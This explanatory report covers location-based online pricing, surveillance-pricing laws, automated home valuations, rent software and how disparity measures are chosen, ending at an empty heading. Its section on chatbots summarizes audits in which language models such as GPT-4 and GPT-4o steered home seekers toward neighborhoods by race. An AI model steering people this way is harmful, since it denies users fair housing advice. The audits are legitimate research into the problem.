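When a shopper asked the Princeton Review for a price, the web address of the results page ended with the shopper's ZIP code. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues describe a program that replaced the ZIP code, loaded the page and saved the price. The rest of the request stayed the same, so any difference in price came from the ZIP code, unless prices also changed over time or at random.

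Repeating the request helps rule out chance. The Journal checked the price of a stapler 20 times in each ZIP code, according to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal* (2012). If a store chose between two prices by coin toss on each visit, the chance that all 20 visits from one ZIP code would get the same price is about 1 in 500,000. A store may also remember visitors and keep showing them the same price, so the program has to look like a new shopper each time.

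The students visited each ZIP code's page only once in August 2015, but the prices were consistent with those they had collected in March. In some states, every ZIP code had the same price, which would not happen if prices were assigned at random as a test.

These requests can show that the ZIP code changes the price, but not why. To infer the pricing rule, the auditor gathers facts about each ZIP code, such as its residents' income or its distance from a competitor's store, and looks for the one that best predicts the price. This inference relies on correlation because the auditor cannot move a competitor's store to see whether the price changes.

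### Staples, 2012

Staples' website showed one woman a price of $14.29 for a Swingline stapler and another, who lived a few miles away, a price of $15.79 for the same stapler, about 10 percent more. The Wall Street Journal then tested the site from more than 42,000 ZIP codes and found as many as three prices for a single item. Prices varied for about a third of the more than 1,000 randomly chosen products it checked, and the discounted prices were 8 percent lower on average, according to Palisades Hudson, a financial advisory firm.

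Shoppers generally saw the lower price if an OfficeMax or Office Depot store was within 20 miles. The Journal also tested income, race and other factors, but distance from a rival's store explained more than 90 percent of the pattern, according to the passages quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013). The Journal believed Staples estimated each shopper's ZIP code from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. These estimates are sometimes wrong, so some shoppers probably saw the price for another area.

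*Retailers adjusting online prices depending on income and location* (The Verge Today, 2012) reports that average income was about $59,900 in areas that tended to get discounts and $48,700 in areas that tended to see higher prices. A rule based only on distance from a rival store can produce this pattern. Suppose shoppers within 20 miles of a rival store get the discount, and 90 percent of people in richer areas live that close, compared with 70 percent in poorer areas. People in poorer areas are then three times as likely to see the higher price. But most of them still get the discount, and at the two stapler prices above, people in poorer areas pay an average of $14.74, only 30 cents more than people in richer areas. The mathbabe headline therefore overstates the finding.

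Staples acknowledged varying its prices by location, online and in stores, because of "a variety of factors" that included "costs of doing business", but it did not explain its formula in detail. The Journal also found that Staples showed the higher price 86 percent of the time in ZIP codes that had a Staples store but were far from a competitor (BGR, 2012). Competition explains this result better than cost does. Where shoppers had no other store to go to, Staples had less reason to offer a discount, and a low online price might have taken sales from its own store. Delivery to remote places may well cost more, but that would not explain why prices were higher in ZIP codes with a Staples store.

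### The Princeton Review, 2015

The Harvard students collected prices for the company's cheapest package of online SAT tutoring from 32,989 ZIP codes. The package cost $2,760 in 74 percent of the ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18 percent and $3,240 in 8 percent. The table also includes the two more expensive packages, with prices from ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*. Each package included 24 hours with a tutor.

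| Package | Lowest price | Highest price | Difference | Difference per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | $2,760 | $3,240 | 17% | $20 |
| Master | $3,960 | $5,160 | 30% | $50 |
| Premier | $6,600 | $8,400 | 27% | $75 |

The company appeared to set prices by region. For the Private package, every ZIP code in 31 states had the lowest price, and every ZIP code in New Jersey, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont had the highest. Some boundaries were odd, such as the one that ran through Binghamton, New York, where the price was $2,760 in two ZIP codes and $3,000 in two others.

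The students did not examine race. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, by Larson, Mattu and Angwin, describes how ProPublica improved the students' program, collected prices for all three packages and matched the Premier prices to census data. ProPublica dropped areas with missing or unreliable figures, which left 26,892 census areas that approximate ZIP codes. Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as everyone else to live in a higher-price area. People in areas with median incomes above $73,632 were about twice as likely as others to face a higher price.

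Income did not fully explain why Asian residents were more likely than others to face a higher price. They were 2.2 times as likely in areas below the national median income and 1.4 times as likely in areas above it. However, Asians made up only a little over 8 percent of the population in the higher-price areas, compared with 4.9 percent nationally.

Region is a more likely explanation than the makeup of individual neighborhoods. ProPublica gives the example of a ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, where 70.5 percent of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. The Premier package cost $8,400 there, but the company charged the same price throughout the New York City area, including Manhattan. Larson and colleagues found similar results when they left out New York City, but they did not compare neighborhoods within the same pricing region, where they would have found little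 or no gap.

The Princeton Review made much the same point, saying that its higher-price areas also had more journalists, financial workers and Democratic voters than other places. It called the differences in impact "incidental". This explanation is a reasonable answer to a charge that the company singled out Asian customers, but it does not change what those customers paid.

The company said its prices reflected its costs and the competition in each market. Vafa and colleagues had assumed that online customers everywhere shared the same group of tutors, in which case the cost should not depend on the customer's address. The company replied that tutors usually lived in the same area as their students and taught either online or in person. If so, higher wages in New York could justify a higher price there. But the regional difference was $20 an hour for the cheapest package and $75 for the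 most expensive one, Premier. Wages could explain both differences only if pay varied much more between regions for Premier tutors than for tutors in the cheapest package, and the company did not publish tutors' wages.

### Why different groups paid more

Staples offered discounts where it had competition. Stores tend to cluster where many customers have money to spend, so people in poorer places with few stores paid more. The Princeton Review charged more in regions that it considered expensive or less competitive, and these had more high-income and Asian residents than the rest of the country. Other researchers had expected online sellers to charge more in ZIP codes that looked affluent, as *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) explains. The Princeton Review's prices mostly fit that expectation, but Staples' did not.

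Redlining usually divides neighborhoods within a city, and neither pricing rule was well suited to doing that. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, several times the area of Chicago. If Office Depot had a store near the center of such a city, the rule would give the discount to Black and white neighborhoods alike, while shoppers in a mostly white rural county might pay full price. VentureBeat does mention less wealthy urban customers among those who paid more, so some city neighborhoods did not get the discount. The Princeton Review charged a single price across New York City, so its prices could not differ between neighborhoods there. It also charged higher prices more often in wealthy areas, the reverse of the pattern in redlining.

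A company could set prices by location in a way that follows old lines of racial segregation. For example, if it gave discounts only to shoppers within a mile of a competitor's store, Black residents would often miss out in a city whose Black neighborhoods have few stores. The effect depends on the pricing rule and on where people live.

### Prices that vary by place, by person or at random

Suppose two neighbors look up the same blender at the same moment. If the price depends only on location, both see the same price, though someone in another ZIP code may see a different one. If the store uses personal data, the neighbors may see different prices because one of them often buys expensive kitchen goods. If the store is testing prices at random, they may also see different prices, but the difference is unrelated to who they are. Average prices for large groups of shoppers should then be about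 equal.

An audit that changes only the ZIP code can detect pricing by place. It will usually miss personal pricing, because the auditing program has no shopping history for the store to use. An auditor can find personal pricing by using accounts with different histories to request a price from the same place at the same time. The auditor also needs several accounts with identical histories to recognize a random price test.

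Companies can combine these methods. Rosetta Stone, which sells language courses, told the Journal that it tested different product bundles in different places and adjusted its suggestions based on how a visitor had reached its site. A test that assigns different prices to whole areas can look like a permanent geographic rule while it is running.

Recent tests of retailers and booking sites have mostly involved location. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that in 2025 a reporter at a San Francisco news outlet changed a web browser's location and found that New York hotel rooms cost more for someone in San Francisco than for someone in Phoenix or the Midwest. The cost of providing a room in New York hardly depends on where the guest books it, so cost is a weaker explanation here than it is for tutoring. But one reporter's searches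 cannot show how common the practice is.

Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys, who said its app showed lower prices to people in the parking lot than to people inside the store. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes a test with the opposite result, in which a television cost $499 inside and $599 in the parking lot. In both accounts, the price depended on the phone's location within a single ZIP code, so comparing prices across ZIP codes would not have revealed the difference.

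There is less evidence for personal pricing. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley notes that many people believe grocery stores, airlines and ride-hailing companies use personal pricing, but that public evidence is limited. Kroger, a grocery chain that tracks its customers' purchases, denies using personal data to set prices.

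### The Federal Trade Commission's findings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying "surveillance pricing" in July 2024. It demanded documents from companies that sell pricing tools and advice to other businesses, rather than from retailers. Its first findings (FTC, 2025) drew on documents from six of these companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total. Some of their tools set prices for a group of stores, while others could use a shopper's browsing and purchase records to choose a discount for that person. Several of the companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent.

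In an FTC example that closely resembles the Staples case, an office-supply retailer could set each store's prices using those of a nearby competitor, then show website visitors the prices at the store closest to them. This is pricing by place, even though the website has to locate the visitor.

The FTC's findings show what the tools can do, but not how often shoppers pay more because of them. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went beyond this evidence when she said in the press release that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set individual prices. The staff paper contains only hypothetical examples, partly because the agency had to protect trade secrets, and does not count the clients that charged individuals different prices. Some of the companies also objected that their tools were not designed for that purpose.

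Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the release of these findings, later became chairman and promised a final report, according to BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam* (2025). In May 2026, consumer groups were still asking the agency to publish its full results (National Consumers League comments, 2026).

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which companies may break the law if they use personal data to set prices without telling customers. Ferguson said the agency had no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. According to *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* (Wolff, Libin and colleagues, 2026), the proposal says shoppers expect to see the same price as anyone else "at the same place and time." By that standard, Staples' two stapler prices would probably be acceptable, since the shoppers were in different places. FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten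 prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that the agency also accepts that prices can differ between neighborhoods because of supply and demand.

In October, the agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices and pay. Unlike the companies in the first study, these sell directly to consumers, so their answers could show what people paid.

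### Disclosure laws and bans

New York was the first state to require a warning about these prices. Since November 10, 2025, most businesses that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data have had to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside the price. *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*, by Melcher, Culp and Jones, explains that the law counts anything reasonably linkable to a person or device as personal data. According to BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*, the state attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation without proving harm, but customers cannot sue under the law.

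New York's disclosure law can cover prices based on a ZIP code. Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) gives the example of a hotel site that charges more to customers booking from a "high-income" ZIP code. But the required disclosure does not reveal which data the company used or whether the customer is paying more than others. A shopper would still have to try other ZIP codes to find out. The law exempts insurers, as well as ride fares that use location only to calculate distance and time, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026).

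Other governments have chosen bans. On July 23, 2026, New Jersey's governor signed one aimed at grocery prices. It covers personal data that companies collect online or through cameras and sensors in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws, and Seattle adopted a ban in October. On November 12, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The ban allows loyalty programs and discounts for groups such as students and veterans. New York's legislature passed a statewide ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

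A ban on using personal data would probably not stop a chain from charging more in one town's store than in another's, since the chain can set both prices without knowing anything about individual shoppers. It is harder to say whether a ban would cover a website that uses a shopper's IP address to find the nearest store and then shows that store's prices. The retailer has used data about the shopper to choose the price, but everyone nearby sees the same one. The answer depends on how the law defines personal data and what it exempts.

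## Automated home values and neighborhood advice

Staples and the Princeton Review appeared to set prices by fairly simple rules. Software called an automated valuation model (AVM) instead estimates a home's market value using patterns learned from sales records and property data. In a segregated city, past sales reflect decades in which lenders and buyers avoided Black neighborhoods. Landlords also use software that recommends rents, and home seekers now ask chatbots where to live.

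The Urban Institute found in 2020 that automated valuation models (AVMs) made larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods. Some later writers have reported this as undervaluation, but the errors could be too high or too low. Audits of chatbots found that models from 2023 to early 2025 often recommended different neighborhoods to people of different races. A 2026 test of newer models found almost no difference, but those models only ranked apartments that the researcher had already selected.

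### How a model learns a home's value

To build an AVM, a developer collects past sales along with each home's size, age, location and other features. The developer then adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's estimates are as close as possible to the actual prices. To value another home, the model applies those weights to that home's features.

Suppose identical houses sell for $300,000 in one neighborhood and $225,000 in another, entirely because lenders avoided the second neighborhood. An automated valuation model (AVM) with location data will learn to subtract $75,000 there. Its estimates will be accurate, since buyers do pay about $225,000, but will also carry the effect of past discrimination into the next loan decision.

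Without location data, the model would value all these houses at $262,500 if the two neighborhoods had equal numbers of sales. That is $37,500 too high in the cheaper neighborhood, so a lender that relied on the estimate might lend more than it could recover by selling the house.

National Mortgage News' *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals* describes a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Among people refinancing their homes, the valuation gap between Black and white borrowers was 2.3 percent when the model included race and location and 0.7 percent when it left them out. Location may therefore account for part of the gap, but the test removed both variables together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

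Researchers also disagree about how much of the price difference between real neighborhoods comes from discrimination. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* responds to Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute, who reproduced the results of the Brookings analysis but objected that it ignored buying power. They argued that homes may cost less in majority-Black neighborhoods simply because residents cannot afford to pay more. That could well explain part of the difference, but past discrimination also reduced Black families' income and wealth, so adjusting for buying power may remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

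### Percentage error and undervaluation

The Urban Institute's report, by Michael Neal, Sarah Strochak, Linna Zhu and Caitlin Young, compared AVM estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington. According to DS News, a mortgage trade publication, the errors were larger in dollars in majority-white neighborhoods but larger as a percentage of the sale price in majority-Black ones. For example, an error of $24,000 on a $400,000 home is 6 percent, while a smaller error of $16,000 on a $160,000 home is 10 percent.

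In a follow-up article, *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) attributed the larger percentage errors to consistently lower sale prices.

This kind of percentage error does not show whether the estimate was too high or too low. The invented example below shows three models' estimates for four homes that each sold for $160,000.

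| Estimates | Average percentage error | Average over- or undervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Two at $144,000 and two at $176,000 | 10% | None |
| All four at $144,000 | 10% | 10% too low |
| All four at $176,000 | 10% | 10% too high |

The Urban Institute's result fits any of these patterns, so it is not evidence that AVMs systematically undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods. Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* says the models overvalue homes in communities of color as often as they undervalue them. Yet *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, June 2026) cites the Urban Institute as having found systematic undervaluation.

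Larger errors can still do harm, because a low estimate can make a sale fall through, as the Urban Institute's researchers warned, and a high one can lead a buyer to borrow too much. The researchers, quoted in the trade publication MReport, say AVMs go wrong because they have historically been unable to account for a home's condition and because they need enough comparable sales nearby. A neighborhood with few sales, or with a mix of renovated and neglected houses, will be harder to value whatever its racial makeup.

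"Undervaluation" can also mean that a home sells for less than it would have without discrimination. *To Err Is Automated*, by Neal, Perry and Zhu, found larger percentage errors in majority-Black parts of Atlanta that HOLC had redlined. Its abstract also reports a 49.3 percent "undervaluation" in historically redlined neighborhoods and prices 64.2 percent lower in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones, holding other factors constant. These two figures describe what buyers paid in 2018, not errors by a model. Because the figures are so large, they probably reflect some differences between homes or locations that the researchers' data missed.

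Veros, a company that sells AVMs, studied its own model in Chicago and found that an area's racial makeup had almost no effect on the size of the model's errors, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Veros has an obvious interest in this result. But it also considered the homes' age, size, and how often they sold, and it used a different model in a different city, so both studies could be right.

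### Human appraisers as a comparison

A lender that does not use an AVM usually hires an appraiser, so the fair comparison is with human judgment. In a staff paper for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024) found that appraisals were at least 23 percent more likely to fall below the agreed purchase price in majority-Black neighborhoods than in neighborhoods with no Black residents. This estimate accounts for the individual appraiser and many features of the appraisal. If 10 percent of appraisals were low in the comparison neighborhoods, for example, at least 12.3 percent would be low in the majority-Black ones. Using a second method, which relied on historical racial makeup to isolate the effect, they estimated an increase of at least 13 percent.

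The gap faded when appraisers had worked in the neighborhood before or when other appraisers had recently valued many homes there. This suggests that appraisers relied on a neighborhood's racial makeup when they lacked better information. That would not make the practice any fairer to sellers, but lenders might be able to reduce the gap by giving appraisers more local data.

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's value without anyone meeting the family selling it, so their race cannot influence the estimate as it might when an appraiser visits. Tech Policy Press considers the evidence convincing that AVMs are generally less discriminatory than appraisers, 97 percent of whom are white. But both depend on comparable sales, so an AVM's estimate can still include the discount that past discrimination left in local prices.

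### The federal quality-control rule

Congress ordered federal agencies in 2010 to set quality standards for AVMs, and six agencies issued a joint rule in 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025. The rule told mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages into securities to adopt policies for five purposes:

- ensuring a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protecting against the manipulation of data
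- avoiding conflicts of interest
- testing random samples of estimates
- complying with nondiscrimination laws

The agencies left the details to each company. They set no maximum error and did not require lenders to compare errors between Black and white neighborhoods. A lender with 95 percent of its loans in white neighborhoods could test a random sample, find a small average error and never notice that the model performed poorly elsewhere.

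The strength of the nondiscrimination standard depends on the laws it refers to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the six agencies, has since stopped interpreting the credit law to cover disparate impact. But a lender that ignores unequal errors in home valuations still takes a legal risk under the Fair Housing Act.

The rule also applies to the companies that use AVMs, not to those that build them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026) urges legislators to impose requirements on both lenders and AVM providers.

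### Rent-setting software

Software such as RealPage's uses data on rents and vacancies from many landlords to recommend a rent for each apartment. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the software let landlords avoid competing with one another. Ranade cites an estimate by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim that rents would be about 4 percent higher on average if every landlord in a market used such software. The estimate does not show whether renters in some neighborhoods pay more of the increase than renters in others.

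Ranade tried to find out by studying where five large apartment owners had buildings: AvalonBay, Equity Residential, Essex, Mid-America and UDR. Their annual reports to investors list every property, so he could estimate the companies' share of rented homes in each census tract in 2019. He compared this share with the growth in Zillow's index of asking rents from 2019 to 2023, adjusting for income, racial makeup, vacancy rates and how much of their income tenants already spent on rent. The main analysis covered 583 tracts in ten metropolitan areas. Only 44 of those tracts had populations that were more than half Black or Hispanic.

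Rents rose by 24.3 percent in those 44 tracts and 18.7 percent in the others. To test whether the landlords contributed to this difference, Ranade estimated how rent growth changed as their share rose. The table shows the change in rent growth, in percentage points, for a one-unit increase in his measure of that share.

| Tracts | Comparison | Change in rent growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | Across metropolitan areas | +2.8 |
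| All | Within the same metropolitan area | −3.2 |
| Majority Black or Hispanic | Within the same metropolitan area | +2.4 |
| Others | Within the same metropolitan area | −3.4 |

The study's main result is the difference between the last two rows, which is 5.9 points before rounding. Ranade describes it as extra rent growth in minority tracts where the landlords had a large presence, but it is the difference between two slopes, one for minority tracts and one for the others. One unit on his scale is also very large, equivalent to the landlords going from owning none of a tract's rented homes to owning 172 percent of them. (The recorded share can exceed 100 percent because the landlords' lists and the census count apartments differently.) If the landlords' share doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the estimates imply that rent growth would be about 0.4 points higher in the minority tracts and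 0.5 points lower in the others.

Even this smaller difference is uncertain. Zillow reports rents by ZIP code, so neighboring tracts often have the same figure and are not independent evidence. When Ranade raised the threshold for classifying a tract as minority from 50 to 60 percent, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The study is even weaker evidence about software, because it measures who owned the buildings, not how the owners set rents. Ranade says the Justice Department's complaint named the five landlords, but RealPage was the only defendant in the August 2024 suit. The landlords may also have bought or built in minority neighborhoods where rents were about to rise anyway. A stronger test would track rents in the same buildings before and after they adopted the software and compare them with rents in similar buildings that did not adopt it. Ranade recommends a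 version of this test for future research.

### Asking a chatbot where to live

Steering means guiding home seekers toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected trait such as race. The Fair Housing Act prohibits it. Investigators traditionally look for it by sending two testers of different races, with similar finances and needs, to the same real estate agent. Researchers can run the same test on a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, by changing only the race in a written request.

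Liu, So and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting or buying in the ten largest US cities where most residents belong to minorities. The prompts varied traits such as race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and directed minority home seekers toward neighborhoods with fewer opportunities, as measured by an index of local conditions. People of Color in Tech (2024) describes one example in which it suggested mostly Black, lower-income neighborhoods to a Black woman moving to New York and wealthier, mostly white areas to white people.

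Liu and co-authors also found "default whiteness", meaning that GPT-4 gave people who did not mention their race much the same advice as people who said they were white. If the advice changes only when someone mentions being Black, a Black user could get the default list by not mentioning race, but would have no reason to suspect that mentioning it changed the advice.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven later models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Newer versions have since replaced these too. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the groups that sued Redfin over its minimum home prices.

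The researchers asked each model to suggest five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Some prompts gave only this information, while others added a preference, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family. In a final version, they told the model to work out the buyer's priorities before answering. With 20 runs of each combination, the seven models produced 20,160 responses.

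The researchers then ranked the ZIP codes by how often a model recommended them to one group, such as Black buyers, and again by that group's share of residents. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if there is no relationship. A clearly positive result suggests that the model steers Black buyers toward Black neighborhoods.

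When the prompt included no preferences, at least one of the seven models steered buyers toward their own group in nearly every combination of city and race. Generally only one model steered Black buyers this way in Chicago, Houston and New York, but more did in Los Angeles. The paper gives a strength of 90 percent for Mistral Large there, presumably meaning a correlation of 0.9. Adding a preference usually increased the number of models that steered. When buyers wanted a home for a family in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black buyers and mainly North Side ones to everyone else.

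Steering also varied by city and prompt. Prompts about budget and commuting produced little steering outside Houston. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the pattern for Black buyers, and asking the models to infer priorities led them to recommend mostly white ZIP codes to Black and Hispanic buyers. That instruction often weakened steering for Black buyers elsewhere but had mixed effects for white and Hispanic buyers. A developer who tested a model only in Houston could miss its tendency to send Black buyers to Black neighborhoods in Chicago.

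The results for white buyers are harder to interpret because, if a model also recommends mostly white areas to people who do not state their race, a high correlation for white buyers may reflect its usual list rather than a response to their race. The clearest evidence of steering is the Chicago comparison, where only the stated race changed. However, most people do not state their race when they look for a home, so the audit is probably better evidence that these models could steer buyers than of how often they did.

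### Newer models ranking a fixed list

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a narrower task. Each model had to recommend five apartments from a list of 120 real ones in response to a request from an imaginary New York renter. The request came with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name or a statement that the renter had a housing voucher. The rest of the request, the list and its order stayed the same.

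Of 48 comparisons between these versions, 47 showed no statistically significant difference in the rent, commute or overall suitability of the recommended apartments. In the exception, Claude Opus 5 recommended apartments that were $27.60 a month cheaper to people with vouchers. Lo also found no significant differences between the recommended neighborhoods. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical recommended tract was 4.2 percent Black when the request had no name and 4.7 percent Black with either kind of name. The answers varied more when the same question was repeated than when the renter's identity was changed.

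The models had a different problem that affected everyone. When renters said rent mattered most, GPT-5.6 Luna recommended apartments that cost an average of $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones on the list.

Lo's test doesn't establish that newer models have stopped steering, because it differed from the earlier tests in several ways. It used names, which are a subtler signal than a stated race. The apartments were also expensive, and the recommended ones were in tracts with a typical household income of about $158,000 and a 38 percent nonwhite population. The typical New York tract has an income of about $82,000 and is 76 percent nonwhite. The model therefore had few listings in lower-income, mostly nonwhite neighborhoods to recommend to Black renters.

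Most importantly, the models did not choose where to search. Steering may happen when a chatbot picks neighborhoods but not when it ranks apartments it is given. If so, a housing app could avoid much of the problem by using ordinary search software to find every suitable home and the language model only to rank them. Lo proposes testing this with the same models and renters in both situations but has not yet done so.

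The distinction also matters for a chatbot connected to a listing service, such as ChatGPT with Zillow's app. A user who asks for two-bedroom apartments in a particular neighborhood has already chosen the area, while one who asks where to look leaves the chatbot to choose, as GPT-4o did for Chicago families in the earlier audit.

The law on this is unsettled, because Congress wrote the Fair Housing Act with landlords, lenders and agents in mind. But a model that gives a different answer because a buyer says she is Black looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact, so the federal retreat from disparate-impact claims would matter less here than for home valuations or rents.

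## How the choice of measure changes the finding

The same service map can show a large racial gap, a small one or none, depending on how researchers measure the gap. Anyone studying delivery, broadband, insurance or fares has to decide which figures to compare, what to hold constant and how to divide up the city.

### Ratios and gaps

A coverage ratio divides one group's coverage by another's:

Coverage ratio = (Black residents served ÷ all Black residents) ÷ (white residents served ÷ all white residents)

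A ratio of 1 means equal coverage. Amazon's ratio in Chicago was 0.55 because its service covered 54 percent of Black residents and 98 percent of white residents, a gap of 44 percentage points. Black residents were also 23 times as likely to lack the service, since 46 percent of them lacked it, compared with 2 percent of white residents. All three numbers are correct, but the last is very sensitive to small changes in white residents' coverage. If 3 percent of white residents had lacked the service, that number would have fallen from 23 to about 15, while the coverage ratio would hardly have changed.

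*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination. Lenders often calculated an "adverse impact ratio", which compares approval rates between groups. US employment regulators use the same kind of ratio and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule, but lending regulators had not told lenders which measure to use or what result was too low. Two lenders with identical approval rates could therefore disagree about whether they had a problem.

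### What to adjust for

An adjusted gap, unlike a raw gap, compares only neighborhoods that are alike in some chosen respect, such as the number of potential customers. In the invented city below, a company serves 90 percent of neighborhoods with many potential customers and 10 percent of those with few.

| Neighborhoods | Served, many customers | Served, few customers | Served, total |
|---|---|---|---|
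| Mostly white | 36 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Mostly Black | 9 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The raw gap is 48 percentage points. It falls to zero after adjusting for customer numbers, because the company treated neighborhoods with similar numbers of customers alike. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends partly on why the mostly Black neighborhoods have fewer customers. If past lending refusals and job discrimination left their residents with less to spend, the adjustment removes the effect critics mean when they say a map repeats old segregation. If the company's own earlier lack of service kept customers away, as slow internet offers may have done, the adjustment also hides the company's part in the gap.

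Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* why adjusting for nothing is not a solution. A study that leaves out a relevant factor can find discrimination where there is none, a problem called omitted-variable bias. Included-variable bias occurs when a study adjusts for an irrelevant factor, or for an obvious proxy for race, which can hide discrimination.

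Their example of the second error is the Duke Power Company's requirement that workers have a high school diploma to be promoted. The rule held back Black workers, and in 1971 the Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance. A study that compared only workers with the same education would probably have found a smaller racial gap, because it would have treated the unjustified rule as a legitimate reason for the gap. Similarly, a study of redlining that adjusted for the borrower's neighborhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders discriminated by avoiding certain neighborhoods. But leaving out the ZIP code can cause omitted-variable bias.

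Jung and co-authors propose a compromise called risk-adjusted regression. The researcher first uses all available information, including race, to estimate how well a decision would serve the decision maker's legitimate goal. For a loan, this might be the chance that the borrower repays. The researcher then compares groups after adjusting only for that estimate, so a ZIP code counts only as far as it helps predict repayment. Finally, the researcher checks how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence the results to overturn them. When Jung and co-authors applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The gap was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that adjusted for everything in the data.

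For a delivery company, the estimate would be the expected profit from serving each ZIP code, which outsiders rarely have the data to calculate. In the invented city, customer numbers do predict profit, so risk-adjusted regression would probably find no gap there either. The method can show that a company gives distance or income more weight than profit justifies, but it assumes that profit is a legitimate basis for deciding who gets the service.

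A lender interviewed by Black and colleagues used an even more forgiving benchmark. It considered a model low-risk if the predicted difference in default rates between Black and white borrowers was no larger than the historical difference. This treats the whole historical difference as justified, whatever caused it. A more informative approach is to publish the raw gap and show how much each adjustment changes it, so that readers can reject any adjustment they consider unfair.

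### How boundaries change the result

Suppose a city has four blocks of 1,000 people each, and every resident is either Black or white. Two blocks are 80 percent Black and have no service. The other two are 20 percent Black and have full service. The served blocks contain 400 of the city's 2,000 Black residents and 1,600 of its 2,000 white residents, so coverage is 20 percent for Black residents and 80 percent for white residents.

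Now suppose an analyst has data only for pairs of blocks, each made up of one served and one unserved block. Each pair has 1,000 Black residents, 1,000 white residents and service for half its people. The analyst does not know which half, so the usual method is to assume that coverage is spread evenly across all the residents.

| Areas in the analysis | Black residents covered | White residents covered | Coverage ratio |
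|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate blocks | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Two pairs, each with one served and one unserved block | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Two pairs, one fully served and one unserved | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

The gap disappears in the second row although nobody gained or lost service. This is the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena and colleagues distinguish the scale effect of using larger or smaller areas from the zonal effect of moving their boundaries. The last two rows both divide the city into two areas of 2,000 people and differ only in where the boundaries are.

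Internet speeds can differ between addresses on the same street, so an average for a larger area may hide these differences. This problem is less serious if the analyst's areas match the company's, as they mostly did in Bloomberg's study of Amazon. Very small areas reduce the error, but census estimates for them are less reliable.

Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible sets of areas and reporting how the results change. Without this check, a company could choose boundaries that make its gap disappear, or a critic could choose ones that maximize it. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, compare such choices to gerrymandering, drawing election districts to favor one side.

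### Why neighboring areas are not independent

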